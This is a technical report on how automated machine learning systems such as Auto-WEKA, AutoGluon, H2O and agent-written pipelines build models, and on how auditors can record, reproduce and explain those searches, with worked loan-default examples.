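# Explaining and auditing machine learning models built by automated pipelines

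## What an automated search builds and why it is hard to audit

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that searches for a good predictive model for a dataset. The user supplies a table, names the column to predict and picks a score, such as the share of correct predictions. The software then prepares the data, tries learning algorithms, adjusts their settings and, in most systems, combines several of the models into one. The result is a pipeline, which includes every step from raw data to prediction. For a loan application, the pipeline might fill in a missing income, convert the applicant's occupation into numbers, pass the row to a dozen models and average their outputs.

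An automated search lets a person with little training in statistics get an accurate model. Whoever must explain or audit that model later has a harder job, because nobody chose its parts by hand and so nobody can recall why they are there.

### The problem that the software solves

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that somebody must fix before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Researchers long treated the choice of algorithm and the choice of hyperparameters as separate problems. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, joined them into one, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH:

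$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible hyperparameter settings for algorithm $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, such as the share of wrong predictions. The data is split into training and validation parts in $k$ different ways. The solution is the algorithm and setting with the lowest average loss on the validation parts.

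The formula minimizes only the loss. A lender may also care whether the model relies on an applicant's postcode, or whether a loan officer can understand it. These concerns affect the search only if the lender builds them into the list of algorithms or the loss before the search starts.

Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree. Choosing a support vector machine at the root, for example, adds the settings specific to that method to the search. They included 39 classification methods: 27 that work alone, 10 that wrap another method and 2 that combine up to five others. They also included three search procedures and eight evaluation procedures for selecting input columns. A full pipeline adds more choices of the same kind. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) describes a pipeline as a graph of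 steps, with an algorithm to select and configure at every node.

### One search on a table of loans

Suppose a lender has a table of 10,000 past loans that records each applicant's income, debts and occupation, and whether the applicant defaulted. The lender lets an automated search choose from three algorithms (logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees) and from a range of values for each hyperparameter. These options define the search space, the set of pipelines that the search may try. Each complete pipeline it tries is a candidate.

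In an invented example, the software sets aside 2,000 of 10,000 loans. The first candidate fills missing incomes with the median, fits a logistic regression to the other 8,000 loans, and predicts the wrong outcome for 14% of the held-out loans. Another candidate, which uses boosted trees of depth six, gets 12% wrong. The software stores each candidate with its score.

To pick what to try next, Auto-WEKA and many later systems use Bayesian optimization. After every trial the software refits a statistical model that predicts, from the scores so far, how large the error of an untried setting would be. If $c_{\min}$ is the lowest error yet and $c(\lambda)$ is the uncertain error of an untried setting $\lambda$, the software looks for the setting with the highest expected improvement:

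$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\ 0\}\right]$$

With $c_{\min}$ at 12%, a setting that has even odds of an 11% or a 15% error has an expected improvement of 0.5 percentage points. A setting that would certainly give an 11.8% error has an expected improvement of only 0.2 points. The software therefore trains a model with the first setting, although its average error of 13% is worse than what the lender already has. It then adds the result to the history and repeats the loop until the time budget runs out.

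The choice of an individual candidate can have even less reasoning behind it. SMAC, one of the two optimizers that Thornton and colleagues tested, draws every second candidate at random in case its statistical model is misleading, so half of the candidates in such a search have no explanation beyond the random draw. SMAC can also drop a candidate after testing it on only one of the $k$ validation splits, so a rejected candidate's score may rest on a fraction of the data.

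### Two ways of combining the candidates

Most AutoML systems do not hand over the single best candidate. They build an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several base models.

A weighted ensemble outputs a weighted average of its base models' outputs. The usual way to set the weights is greedy ensemble selection, a procedure from 2004 that auto-sklearn, AutoGluon, Auto-PyTorch and MLJAR all use, according to *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023). It starts from the base model with the lowest loss on held-out data. Then it adds one model at a time, always the one that most improves the average. *TabRepo* (2023) gives the rule for the $n$-th pick, where $\tilde{y}_j$ stands for the predictions of model $j$ and $y$ for the true outcomes:

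$$j_n = \operatorname*{argmin}_{j}\ \mathcal{L}\left(\frac{1}{n}\Big(\tilde{y}_{j} + \sum_{c=1}^{n-1} \tilde{y}_{j_c}\Big),\ y\right)$$

A model may enter more than once, and its weight is the number of times it enters. A toy case with two held-out applicants shows the effect.

| Base model | Predicted risk for the applicant who defaulted | Predicted risk for the applicant who repaid | Mean squared error |
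|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.171 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.200 |

The procedure begins with the boosted trees. Averaging in the random forest would raise the error to 0.158, because the forest makes nearly the same mistakes as the boosted trees. Averaging in the neural network lowers it to 0.141. The best third pick is the boosted trees again, which lowers the error to 0.136. If the procedure stops there, the boosted trees have weight 2/3, the neural network 1/3 and the random forest 0, although the forest alone has a lower error than the neural network. A model's weight in such an ensemble measures how well it complements the other models rather than how accurate it is alone.

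The calculation takes little compute because the search has already stored every base model's held-out predictions. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) describes Auto-sklearn running it over its 50 best models. The software can then delete any model given zero weight.

A stacked ensemble replaces the average with a trained meta-model that takes the base models' predictions as inputs. If the loan amount is also an input, the meta-model could learn, for example, to give more weight to the neural network on large loans and to the trees on small ones. H2O AutoML combines its models this way. Stacking generally keeps all the base models, while greedy selection keeps a few.

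If boosted trees have memorized their training loans, their predictions on those loans look almost perfect, and a meta-model trained on those predictions will rely far too heavily on the trees when it scores new applicants. Out-of-fold prediction avoids this problem. The software splits the data into, say, eight chunks and trains eight copies of each base model, each on a different seven. Each copy predicts only the chunk left out of its training. Together, these predictions cover the whole table, and the meta-model trains on them alone.

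### AutoGluon's layered stack

AutoGluon, an open-source Python library that began at Amazon, uses both kinds of combination at once. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *AutoGluon-Tabular*, describe the training procedure, which for a two-layer stack runs as follows:

1. Train a fixed list of model types on the original columns, with $k$ copies of each, and collect their out-of-fold predictions.
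2. Append those predictions to the table as new columns, next to the original ones.
3. Train the same list of model types, with the same hyperparameters, on the wider table.
4. Run greedy ensemble selection to weight the results.

Older stacking methods used a simple meta-model on top. In AutoGluon, every model in the upper layer is as complex as those below it, and it receives an applicant's income both directly and through each lower model's prediction. Erickson and colleagues also point out that some algorithms decide when to stop training by checking the held-out chunk, so their out-of-fold predictions are slightly too good, and each further layer can magnify the error. To reduce this error, AutoGluon repeats the chunking with new random splits when time allows and averages the predictions.

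By default, AutoGluon performs no search in the CASH sense. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of AutoML systems, notes that it skips both pipeline search and hyperparameter tuning and trains a predetermined set of models. According to AutoGluon's *How It Works*, the developers chose this set by evaluating 1,310 models on 200 datasets and keeping the configurations that did well. If a lender's pipeline contains a four-layer neural network with a dropout rate of 0.1008, the reason may therefore have nothing to do with the lender's loans.

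The same guide gives the number of trained models as $M \times N \times K + 1$, for $M$ layers of $N$ models with $K$ copies each, plus the final weighting. In a demonstration that AutoGluon's developers logged on October 31, 2026, the "best" setting called for two layers of 108 models with eight folds, or 1,729 models. That is an upper limit, since the software fits random forests once instead of eight times. The demonstration was limited to 60 seconds, far less than the developers advise for real use, and twelve models finished in the lower layer and seven in the upper. In the final ensemble, one upper-layer model had a weight of 0.35 and five lower-layer models shared the rest. With a faster machine or another minute, more models would have finished and the ensemble could have been different.

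A simpler run in the same tutorial applies greedy selection to real data. The task was to predict from census columns whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 800 people for training and 200 for validation. AutoGluon trained 11 models, then made six picks that gave four of them weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. One of the models with a weight of 1/3 ranked ninth of the 11 on the validation data and last on the test data. The ensemble got 175 of the 200 validation cases right, three more than the best single model, but on the 9,769 test cases that model got one more right than the ensemble.

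AutoGluon changes quickly, and had reached version 1.6.3 by late November 2026. The 1.6 series introduced a new version of the "extreme" setting, which the developers recommend for machines with a graphics processor. It relies on tabular foundation models, which are large networks already trained on other tables before they are applied to the user's. According to the release notes, *Version 1.6.0*, the new version does not support loading models trained with older ones, and users should retrain them. An auditor who examines a model a year later therefore needs the old software as well as the model.

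### Pipelines that agents write

A language-model agent writes the pipeline's code, runs it, reads the score and revises the code, so it does not have to pick from a list. Probabl's *which ai agents are data scientists* calls the human side of this "agentic data science", in which people orchestrate and oversee agents that loop through machine learning experiments. *iML* (2026) calls systems whose agents write everything from preprocessing to evaluation "code-driven AutoML".

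The main change is in the search space. Classical AutoML searches a space that somebody defined in advance, whereas an agent can modify arbitrary code (*Remember, Don't Re-read*, 2026), so there is no list of what it might have tried. With the lender's table, an agent could add a debt-to-income ratio, drop all loans from before 2015, or rewrite the function that computes the score.

Using an agent also changes the rule for choosing the next candidate. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 agent experiments, models the agent as a policy $\pi(c_t \mid H_{t-1})$, which maps the history of results $H_{t-1}$ to the next configuration $c_t$. Expected improvement does the same job in Bayesian optimization. An auditor with the history, the fitted statistical model and the random seed can recompute expected improvement, but the agent's policy is a language model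 that may produce something else on a second run. Unlike a classical optimizer, an agent usually leaves written reasons for its edits, though the auditor still has to test them.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared classical optimizers with language-model agents on tuning a small language model under a fixed compute budget. Within a fixed search space, the classical optimizers did better. Letting the agents edit the source code narrowed the gap but did not close it, and a hybrid of the two approaches did best. The experiments date from March 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the ranking may not hold today.

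Figures on coding agent use cover software in general, not predictive models specifically. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 21, 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as "already ubiquitous" in newly created projects and reports that they built a large proportion of these almost entirely. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, put use at 90% between May and July. Data scientists probably use agents widely too.

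### What an auditor may lack

Drawing on a recent book, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. For a loan model, the claim might be that it is 88% accurate, and the standard might be a law on credit decisions. Diakopoulos stresses the auditor's independence and suggests calling it an "evaluation" when a product team checks its own system. The auditor's access matters as much as independence. At a minimum, the auditor can feed in cases and observe the outputs. Fuller access includes the model's parameters and source code, and the fullest adds the training data and other context from outside the model.

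This report refers repeatedly to two tools for explaining a model, attributions and surrogate models. An attribution measures how much one input contributed to a prediction, relative to a baseline. If a typical applicant has a 10% predicted risk of default and a particular applicant has 30%, attributions divide the extra 20 percentage points among the inputs, perhaps 15 for existing debt, 8 for a short employment history and minus 3 for a good income. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to the complex model's outputs. It explains the complex model only where the outputs of the two agree.

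Both tools mostly address individual predictions or the model's overall behavior. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for clarifying predictions but overlooking the decisions that come before the model and the quality checks that come after. They propose explaining the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the model's quality as well. An auditor of an automatically built model can ask four separate questions: what the software built, why it chose that, whether the reported score is sound, and what drives a given prediction. Answering one does not answer the others, as another logged run shows.

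On November 28, 2026, AutoGluon's developers trained a two-layer stack on 1,000 rows of the same census data. The final ensemble gave a weight of 1.0 to a single upper-layer model, a set of boosted trees. That model's inputs include the lower layer's predictions, and the prediction times in the log imply that 10 of the 11 lower-layer models must run before it can produce an output. Each prediction therefore depends on about 60 fitted models, counting the copies for each fold, though someone who read only the ensemble weight would count one. An auditor can establish this by taking an inventory of the parts, their connections, the data and the software versions.

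Even a complete inventory would not explain why the search chose this model. The only reason the log records is that the model scored 0.820 on validation data and the runner-up 0.817, on a measure that averages the accuracy in the two classes. An auditor cannot tell from these scores whether boosted trees suit this problem, or whether a different random seed would have reversed the order. Often many different models score about equally well on a task (statisticians call them the Rashomon set), and the search returns one of them.

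The model's score may be unreliable even when we know how the model won. Its score fell from 0.820 to 0.757 on test data, where eight other entries in the results table did better. A search that compares many candidates on the same set of cases favors those that do well on it by chance. Scores can also be too high because of data leakage, which occurs when training or selection uses information that would be missing in real use, such as a column that the bank fills in only after a default.

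Even a complete inventory and an accurate score don't show a rejected applicant what counted against them. In a stacked model, the applicant's income affects the output both directly and through every lower-layer prediction, so a list of the final model's most important inputs might consist mainly of other models' predictions. Attributions to the original columns, often computed as Shapley values, a method from game theory, have to account for both routes.

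Some of this applies to any opaque model. A hand-designed neural network can be just as hard to read, and engineers also try things, forget them and report the best result. Automation adds to the difficulty. An engineer can explain why the network has four layers, even if the reason is only habit, and that gives an auditor something to challenge. An AutoML pipeline's design choices may come from an expected improvement calculation, a random draw or a preset that performed best on other datasets. The search also discards hundreds or thousands of candidates, including, as Erickson and colleagues remark of CASH searches, configurations that no reasonable data scientist would consider. It can also produce a stack of 60 fitted models for a table of 1,000 rows, which few people would build by hand.

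Automation also has an advantage for auditing, because software made every choice and could have logged them all, giving a more complete record than any engineer's notebook. The default settings discard much of this information. Before the main "best" run in October, AutoGluon trained a trial stack on 888 of the 1,000 rows to test whether stacking would overfit, kept stacking enabled, and deleted the trial models. The log showed only the first three configurations in each family, out of 110 configurations in total.

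## Recording the search so that it can be reconstructed

A search record is everything logged about a search, and it lets an outsider reconstruct the search. Most of it has to be saved while the software runs. A lender can retrain a model a year later, but if the software didn't keep the list of loans in the third fold, nobody can work out which loans those were.

### One completed record

The table below shows a completed record, with invented values, for one candidate in the lender's search. The search holds back 2,000 of the 10,000 loans for a final test and scores each candidate by five-fold cross-validation on the other 8,000.

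| Item | Entry for candidate 17 | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Loan table of 10,000 rows, with its hash | Did the lender train on the file it gave the auditor? |
| Splits | List with the fold of each of the 8,000 loans, and the 2,000 test loans | Did any test loan influence the choice of model? |
| Search space | Logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees; tree depth 2 to 10 | Could the search have chosen a simpler model? |
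| Candidate | Median for missing incomes, one column per occupation, 300 boosted trees of depth 6; proposed by expected improvement | What did the winner compete against, and why did the software try it? |
| Status | Completed (candidate 16 ran out of memory) | Did the losing candidates predict badly, or did they crash? |
| Fold scores | 190, 184, 201, 189 and 196 wrong out of 1,600 each, or 12.0% overall | Did the winner lead on every fold or on only one? |
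| Seeds | Root seed 42 and the five model seeds derived from it | Would the same settings give the same model again? |
| Software and hardware | Exact version of every package; eight processor cores, no graphics processor | Can anybody still load and retrain the model? |
| Time budget | 41 seconds used of 60 allowed; 3,600 for the whole search | Did slow models get a fair trial? |
| Stopping rule | Search ended at the time limit, after 80 candidates | Did somebody stop the search at a flattering score? |
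| Human interventions | Analyst removed the postcode column before the search; none since | Which choices did a person make? |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. If a single income in the table changes, the hash changes, so the auditor can confirm the data version even if the record doesn't contain a copy of the loan data.

Failures are common, but they are easy to leave out of the record because they don't appear on the leaderboard. *On Evaluation of AutoML Systems* (Milutinovic, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of eight AutoML systems on 62 datasets that the developers had not seen. The best system produced a working pipeline for 95% of the datasets and the worst for 55%. If every logistic regression in the lender's search crashed on a missing value, the leaderboard would contain only tree models, and a reader might conclude that trees suit loan data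 better.

The record of a search needs more than one seed. In the experiments of *Don't Waste Your Time* (2024), a root seed seeds both the inner cross-validation splits and the optimizer. The optimizer then gives each model its own seed, which generates another for every fold. Someone who has only the root seed needs the same code to derive the others.

"Default" is a poor entry for any setting in the search record, because software may compute the default from the data. For example, H2O AutoML stops training early when the score no longer improves by at least a given tolerance. According to the software's guide, *H2O AutoML*, the default tolerance is 0.001 for tables of at least a million rows and 1/√(number of rows × share of values present) for smaller ones. For 8,000 complete rows, that is about 0.011.

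Human interventions are the hardest to log automatically, because many happen outside the software. For example, an analyst can run a search five times and report only the best run. H2O also lets a second search add its models to the first search's leaderboard if the analyst gives both the same project name and training data. The record therefore has to list every search that was started, including abandoned ones.

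### What existing tools capture

Experiment trackers are the most common starting point. With one extra line of code, the open-source tracker MLflow can log the hyperparameters, training scores, fitted model and software environment of a model built with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library of learning algorithms. These records cover much of the table above for a single model, but less of it for a search.

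By default, MLflow creates entries for only the five best combinations of settings in a scikit-learn search. An example in its guide searches 36 combinations of random forest settings and raises the limit to ten, which leaves 26 without an entry. An auditor should ask for the file in which MLflow saves the full cross-validation results, because the individual entries show only the best combinations and would make the algorithm look less sensitive to its settings than it is.

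MLflow also fails to log some scores. It links a score to a model by recognizing the exact set of predictions that the model returned. If the lender's analyst computes accuracy on only the predictions for applicants under 25, MLflow cannot make the link and does not log the score. Checks for unequal treatment usually take this form. Platforms built around MLflow have logging problems too. Databricks does not automatically log runs that a user starts by hand unless the user turns that logging on. Microsoft's *fabric.mlflow* warns that several AutoML searches running at once under the same experiment name may end up in disorder with MLflow 2.5.0 or older.

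The D3M programme (Data Driven Discovery of Models), funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, required all its AutoML systems to write their pipelines in one shared language, whereas a tracker logs whatever a program does. A D3M pipeline is a graph of steps with declared inputs and outputs, and each step calls a building block from a common library. A standard program runs the graph and records the data, seed, environment, timing and status of the run in a document. Because the pipeline has to run outside the system that produced it, developers cannot hide extra code between the steps. The shared format also lets visual tools compare pipelines from different systems.

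The eight systems that Milutinovic and colleagues describe recorded 160,999 pipelines in a public database, but only 65,866 runs. At least 95,000 of the pipelines, or 59%, therefore have no recorded run and so no recorded score. The run documents describe what a pipeline did when it ran, but not why a search proposed it.

OpenML, a public website for sharing machine learning experiments, best covers the items that trackers tend to neglect. Its tasks fix the dataset and splits in advance, and its users upload their predictions and the pipeline's settings, so others can recompute a score without retraining anything. A lender cannot post its customers' records on a public site, but it could keep the same items in-house.

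Amazon SageMaker Autopilot, a commercial AutoML service, can export its plan as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The notebook lists the candidate pipelines and their hyperparameter ranges, so an engineer can read and change the search space. However, the trial results are stored elsewhere, and an engineer can edit the notebook after the search. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) cites a large study in which few notebooks reproduced their stored results.

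All of these tools can miss what happens before training. Suppose the lender's code joins the loan table to a table of addresses and silently drops everyone without a fixed address. A tracker that starts logging when training starts records only the smaller table. The research tool mlinspect follows the data through preparation code written with common Python libraries. It draws the operations as a graph and can flag the join as the point where some group's share of the data fell. ArgusEyes builds on the same idea and traces rows of the training and test data back to the source records, which can reveal, for example, that one customer is in both sets. Both tools have to recognize the library calls, so they can lose track of the data at a step that uses an unsupported library. Neither keeps a history of the candidates in a search, so they complement a tracker rather than replace it.

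### Why a timed search may not repeat

A second search may produce a different model even when every item in the table has been recorded. Fixing the seed fixes the random draws, but an adaptive search such as Bayesian optimization also uses earlier results to choose new candidates, and those results can depend on how long each candidate takes to run. Suppose candidate 12 finishes in 58 seconds on an otherwise idle machine, under a 60-second limit. The next day another job is using the processor, and the software stops candidate 12 at 60 seconds without a score. Without that score, the optimizer may propose a different candidate 13, whose score then affects the choice of candidate 14. The two searches can therefore diverge even though they use the same data, code and seed.

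*Show Your Work* (2019) notes that adaptive strategies are less reproducible than grids or independent random draws, and that manual search is the least reproducible because different people make different decisions. A predetermined list such as AutoGluon's avoids the problem with adaptive strategies because no candidate depends on another's score, but the time limit still affects how many models finish.

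Parallel computing adds a second source of variation. When several machines test candidates at once, the order in which scores arrive can change what the optimizer proposes next. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes making training repeatable by setting seeds in three libraries, switching off certain graphics processor routines and loading data in a single thread. The paper still could not offer an exactly repeatable result for ASHA, a search method that updates asynchronously.

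The arithmetic can also vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors do not normally fix the order. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) notes that TensorFlow, a popular library for neural networks, has a history of giving different results from the same seed. A difference in the last decimal place rarely matters for one prediction, but it can change which of two nearly tied candidates ranks higher.

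According to its guide, H2O guarantees a repeatable search only if the user limits the number of models instead of the time and excludes neural networks. If the user sets neither limit, H2O applies a time limit of one hour, so a search with the default settings isn't guaranteed to be repeatable.

The same guide prints the leaderboards of two searches from December 2018, one launched from R and one from Python, on the same data, with seed 1 and a limit of 20 models. Of the 22 rows, 16 agree and six differ. Three of the six are neural networks, which H2O had listed as an exception to reproducibility, and two are ensembles that can include them. The sixth is a set of boosted trees with an AUC of 0.726 in the first search and 0.694 in the second. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The guide does not discuss the difference, which might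 come from another software version or machine. It was harmless here because the same kind of ensemble won both searches, with AUCs of 0.7895 and 0.7898.

Repeated runs of a pipeline can have nearly equal overall scores but differ more in their individual predictions. *Evaluating Generic Auto-ML Tools for Computational Pathology* (2021) repeated AutoML runs on tissue images and found more variation in the results for small image tiles than in the overall scores. Two runs of a model that screens applicants could likewise reach different decisions about the same person, so an auditor should compare their predictions for each applicant as well as their accuracy.

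### Replaying the model and replaying the search

A lender that says it has reproduced its model may have loaded the saved model and run it on the same applicants. This confirms only that the file produces the reported predictions. The lender may instead have retrained the selected model from its recorded data, settings and seeds, which is a stricter test. If the predictions match, the auditor knows that the recorded inputs produce this model. Neither test involves the rejected candidates, so neither can show that the search chose the model fairly.

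The auditor can test the pipeline's choice of models without training any. If the record contains every candidate's held-out predictions and the true outcomes, the auditor can recompute the scores, run greedy ensemble selection again and check that it gives the same weights. For a few dozen candidates this takes little computing, and the result does not depend on running time. However, it requires files that many systems discard. By default, *H2O AutoML* does not keep the cross-validation predictions, the models for each fold or the list of which rows were in which fold.

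Rerunning the whole search takes the most computation of any check, and its result is the hardest to interpret. A different winning model does not show that the record is false, because a search with a time limit can end differently even when it was recorded honestly. It is much more serious if recomputing the ensemble weights from the stored predictions does not reproduce the reported weights, because that calculation should give the same result every time.

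### Records of pipelines that agents write

A language-model agent has no fixed search space, so its record has to contain the prompts, the exact language model, each version of the code, and every command the agent ran with its output. Few developers publish this much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most of them built on language models. It found that developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

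One proposal is to store an agent's work as a provenance graph, in which every event links to the events it depends on. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that does this with six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation (a person's sign-off). In the lender's case, the decision to use boosted trees might link to a set of scores, the scores to a table with a new debt-to-income column, and that table to the original loans. An auditor starts at the decision and follows the links back.

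AuditWeave also makes the log tamper-evident. Each event $e_i$ has a hash that covers its content, its position $i$ and the hash of the event before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(i,\ e_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If someone deletes a failed experiment from the middle of the log, the next event still contains the hash of the missing one, so the check fails at that point. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change, as the design implies it must. Recording an event took 22 microseconds, about 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds for a plain list, but this is negligible next to the time it takes to train a model. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

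The guarantee covers only changes made after recording, so AuditWeave relies on the program to log events accurately. A person who controls the storage could also alter an event and recompute all the later hashes. To prevent that, the lender would have to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

A replay package is also meant to make the run repeatable. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs an agent's model calls, tool calls and file changes into a signed "capsule". In one of its four replay modes, the agent's code runs again but receives the language model's stored answers instead of new ones. This worked as intended in all ten test scenarios, none of which called a live model. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system did not yet substitute stored results for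 new tool calls. An agent that had queried the lender's database would have to query it again, and the database may have changed.

NovaFabric's records were also incomplete. They included every expected call to a model or to a tool connected through MCP, a common standard for such connections, but on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. As with AuditWeave, the signature does not prove that the content is true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false capsule, and no later check would detect it.

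Guo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *SMEFT-Pheno-Agent*, avoid some of these problems by keeping the language model out of the replay. Their agent runs particle physics studies in twelve fixed phases. It writes each of its choices, such as the input features and candidate algorithms, to a file before the calculation starts. Conventional software does the calculating, so anyone can repeat it from the files. The log keeps failed attempts even when a later one succeeds. A lender could adopt the same division of work, but its agent would have much less freedom than one that may rewrite any part of the code.

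### When a complete log describes something else

A log can have an entry in every field, with valid hashes and signatures, and still omit something the result depends on because nobody thought to list it. For example, if the lender's scoring script imports a helper file, and the log contains the script's hash but not the helper's, a change to the helper won't show up in the log.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this could happen in 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool for versioning data and pipelines. In DVC, developers list the inputs of each stage, and the tool reruns a stage only if its definition or a listed input has changed. Otherwise it reuses the stored result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla applied this rule to 38,083 successive versions of the projects and compared the listed inputs with the code and settings that each stage actually refers to.

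The rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of versions, however, it would have reused at least one result whose code or settings had changed, and 31% of projects were affected at least once. Evaluation stages, which produce the scores that an auditor reads, had the highest share of outdated results among those reused, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. The researchers also built a checker that verifies signatures, dates and the hashes of all listed inputs. It accepted all 1,237 versions in which the replay had found an outdated result.

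Most of these cases were probably harmless. When the researchers examined 40 of them by hand, 36 involved a real unlisted input, but the change was likely to affect the result in only 14. They estimate that about 1.2% of all versions reused a result that had plausibly changed. The projects are public repositories, many of them small, and the study simulated DVC's decisions without observing what the developers ran.

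One of the projects has real consequences, though. It is the published pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce initial values for residential properties. In January 2024 its developers corrected one line in the script that evaluates the model. The line should have raised estimated values below 1 to 1 before the script computed certain fairness statistics, but it lowered values above 1 to 1 instead. DVC's list of inputs did not include the script, so DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction, and a check of the listed inputs would not have shown that they were outdated. The developers added the scripts to the list in August 2024. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found outdated results in 83 of the 264 versions of the project before that change and in none of the 141 after it.

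The fix can be automated by adding every local file that a stage's Python code imports to its list of inputs. When the researchers did this, the share of affected versions fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stage runs that had to be repeated rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Changes to installed packages are a larger problem. Counting both kinds of change, DVC's rule would have reused a possibly outdated result in 13.2% of versions, and accounting for packages as well raised the share of repeated stage runs to 26.2%.

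Classical AutoML software is less exposed to this problem during the search, because the same program trains the candidates and writes the log. It becomes exposed where users add their own code, such as a script that prepares the table or a custom score. An agent that can edit any file is exposed at every stage.

The most direct test is to rebuild a result on a clean machine using only what the record lists, so that a missing file causes an error instead of going unnoticed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried this with 40 of the suspect cases, chosen from those that looked easiest to run. Only three ran to completion and gave consistent results when repeated on the old version. Many of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. In one of the three that ran, which predicts customer churn, the output had changed because a developer had added 13 input columns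 in a settings file that the pipeline did not list.

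## Finding out why the search chose this pipeline

With a complete search record, the lender can show that candidate 17, a set of boosted trees of depth six, had the lowest error of the 80 candidates. An auditor may still ask whether the depth mattered, whether another setting would have done as well, and whether the pipeline needs all its steps.

An explanation of the search links a pipeline's settings to its score, while an explanation of the model links an applicant's data to a predicted risk. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use the same mathematics for both. Shapley values, for instance, can divide a gain in accuracy among a model's hyperparameters, or a predicted risk among an applicant's income and debts. If an auditor asks why the lender uses boosted trees, a chart of the most important applicant data doesn't answer the question.

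Most methods for explaining a search use a second model to predict a candidate's score from its settings. These methods can only use scores from the search being explained, so they cannot explain a setting that came from a preset, as in AutoGluon.

### Which settings affect the score

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, use functional analysis of variance, or fANOVA, to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from each hyperparameter. They fit a random forest to the settings and scores that the search logged, so the analysis needs no new training runs. The forest predicts the error $\hat{y}$ of any combination of settings. For a set $U$ of one or more hyperparameters, let $\hat{a}_U(\theta_U)$ be the average predicted error when those hyperparameters have the values $\theta_U$ and all the others vary over their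 full ranges. The importance $F_U$ is then:

$$\hat{f}_U(\theta_U) = \hat{a}_U(\theta_U) - \sum_{W \subsetneq U} \hat{f}_W(\theta_W), \qquad F_U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{f}_U(\theta_U)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}(\theta) - \hat{f}_\emptyset)^2\big]}$$

The first equation subtracts the overall mean $\hat{f}_\emptyset$ and the effects of smaller sets of hyperparameters. The second divides the variance of the remainder by the total variance over the search space.

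Suppose the lender tunes only the depth of the boosted trees and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With two values for each, the invented errors are:

| | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Depth 6 | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| Average | 14% | 16% | 15% |

The four errors differ from their mean by 1, 1, 3 and 3 points, so the total variance is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5. The averages for the two learning rates are each 1 point from the mean, which gives the learning rate a variance of 1, or 20% of the total. Both depths have the same average, so the importance of depth is zero. The other 80% comes from the interaction between learning rate and depth, because deeper trees help at the low learning rate and hurt at the high one. A chart of single hyperparameters would make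 depth look irrelevant, although deeper trees cut the error from 16% to 12% at the low learning rate.

In their experiments, Hutter and colleagues found that a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation, even in very large search spaces. An auditor can then concentrate on a few settings instead of asking the lender to defend thirty.

Measuring a hyperparameter's importance over the whole search space may be misleading, however. If the lender allowed learning rates so high that every model using them failed, the learning rate would account for most of the variance in performance, even if all the good candidates used sensible values and differed mainly in depth. *PED-ANOVA* (Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter, 2023) therefore measures importance among the best candidates only. It compares how a hyperparameter's values are distributed in a good group and in a smaller, better group within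 it.

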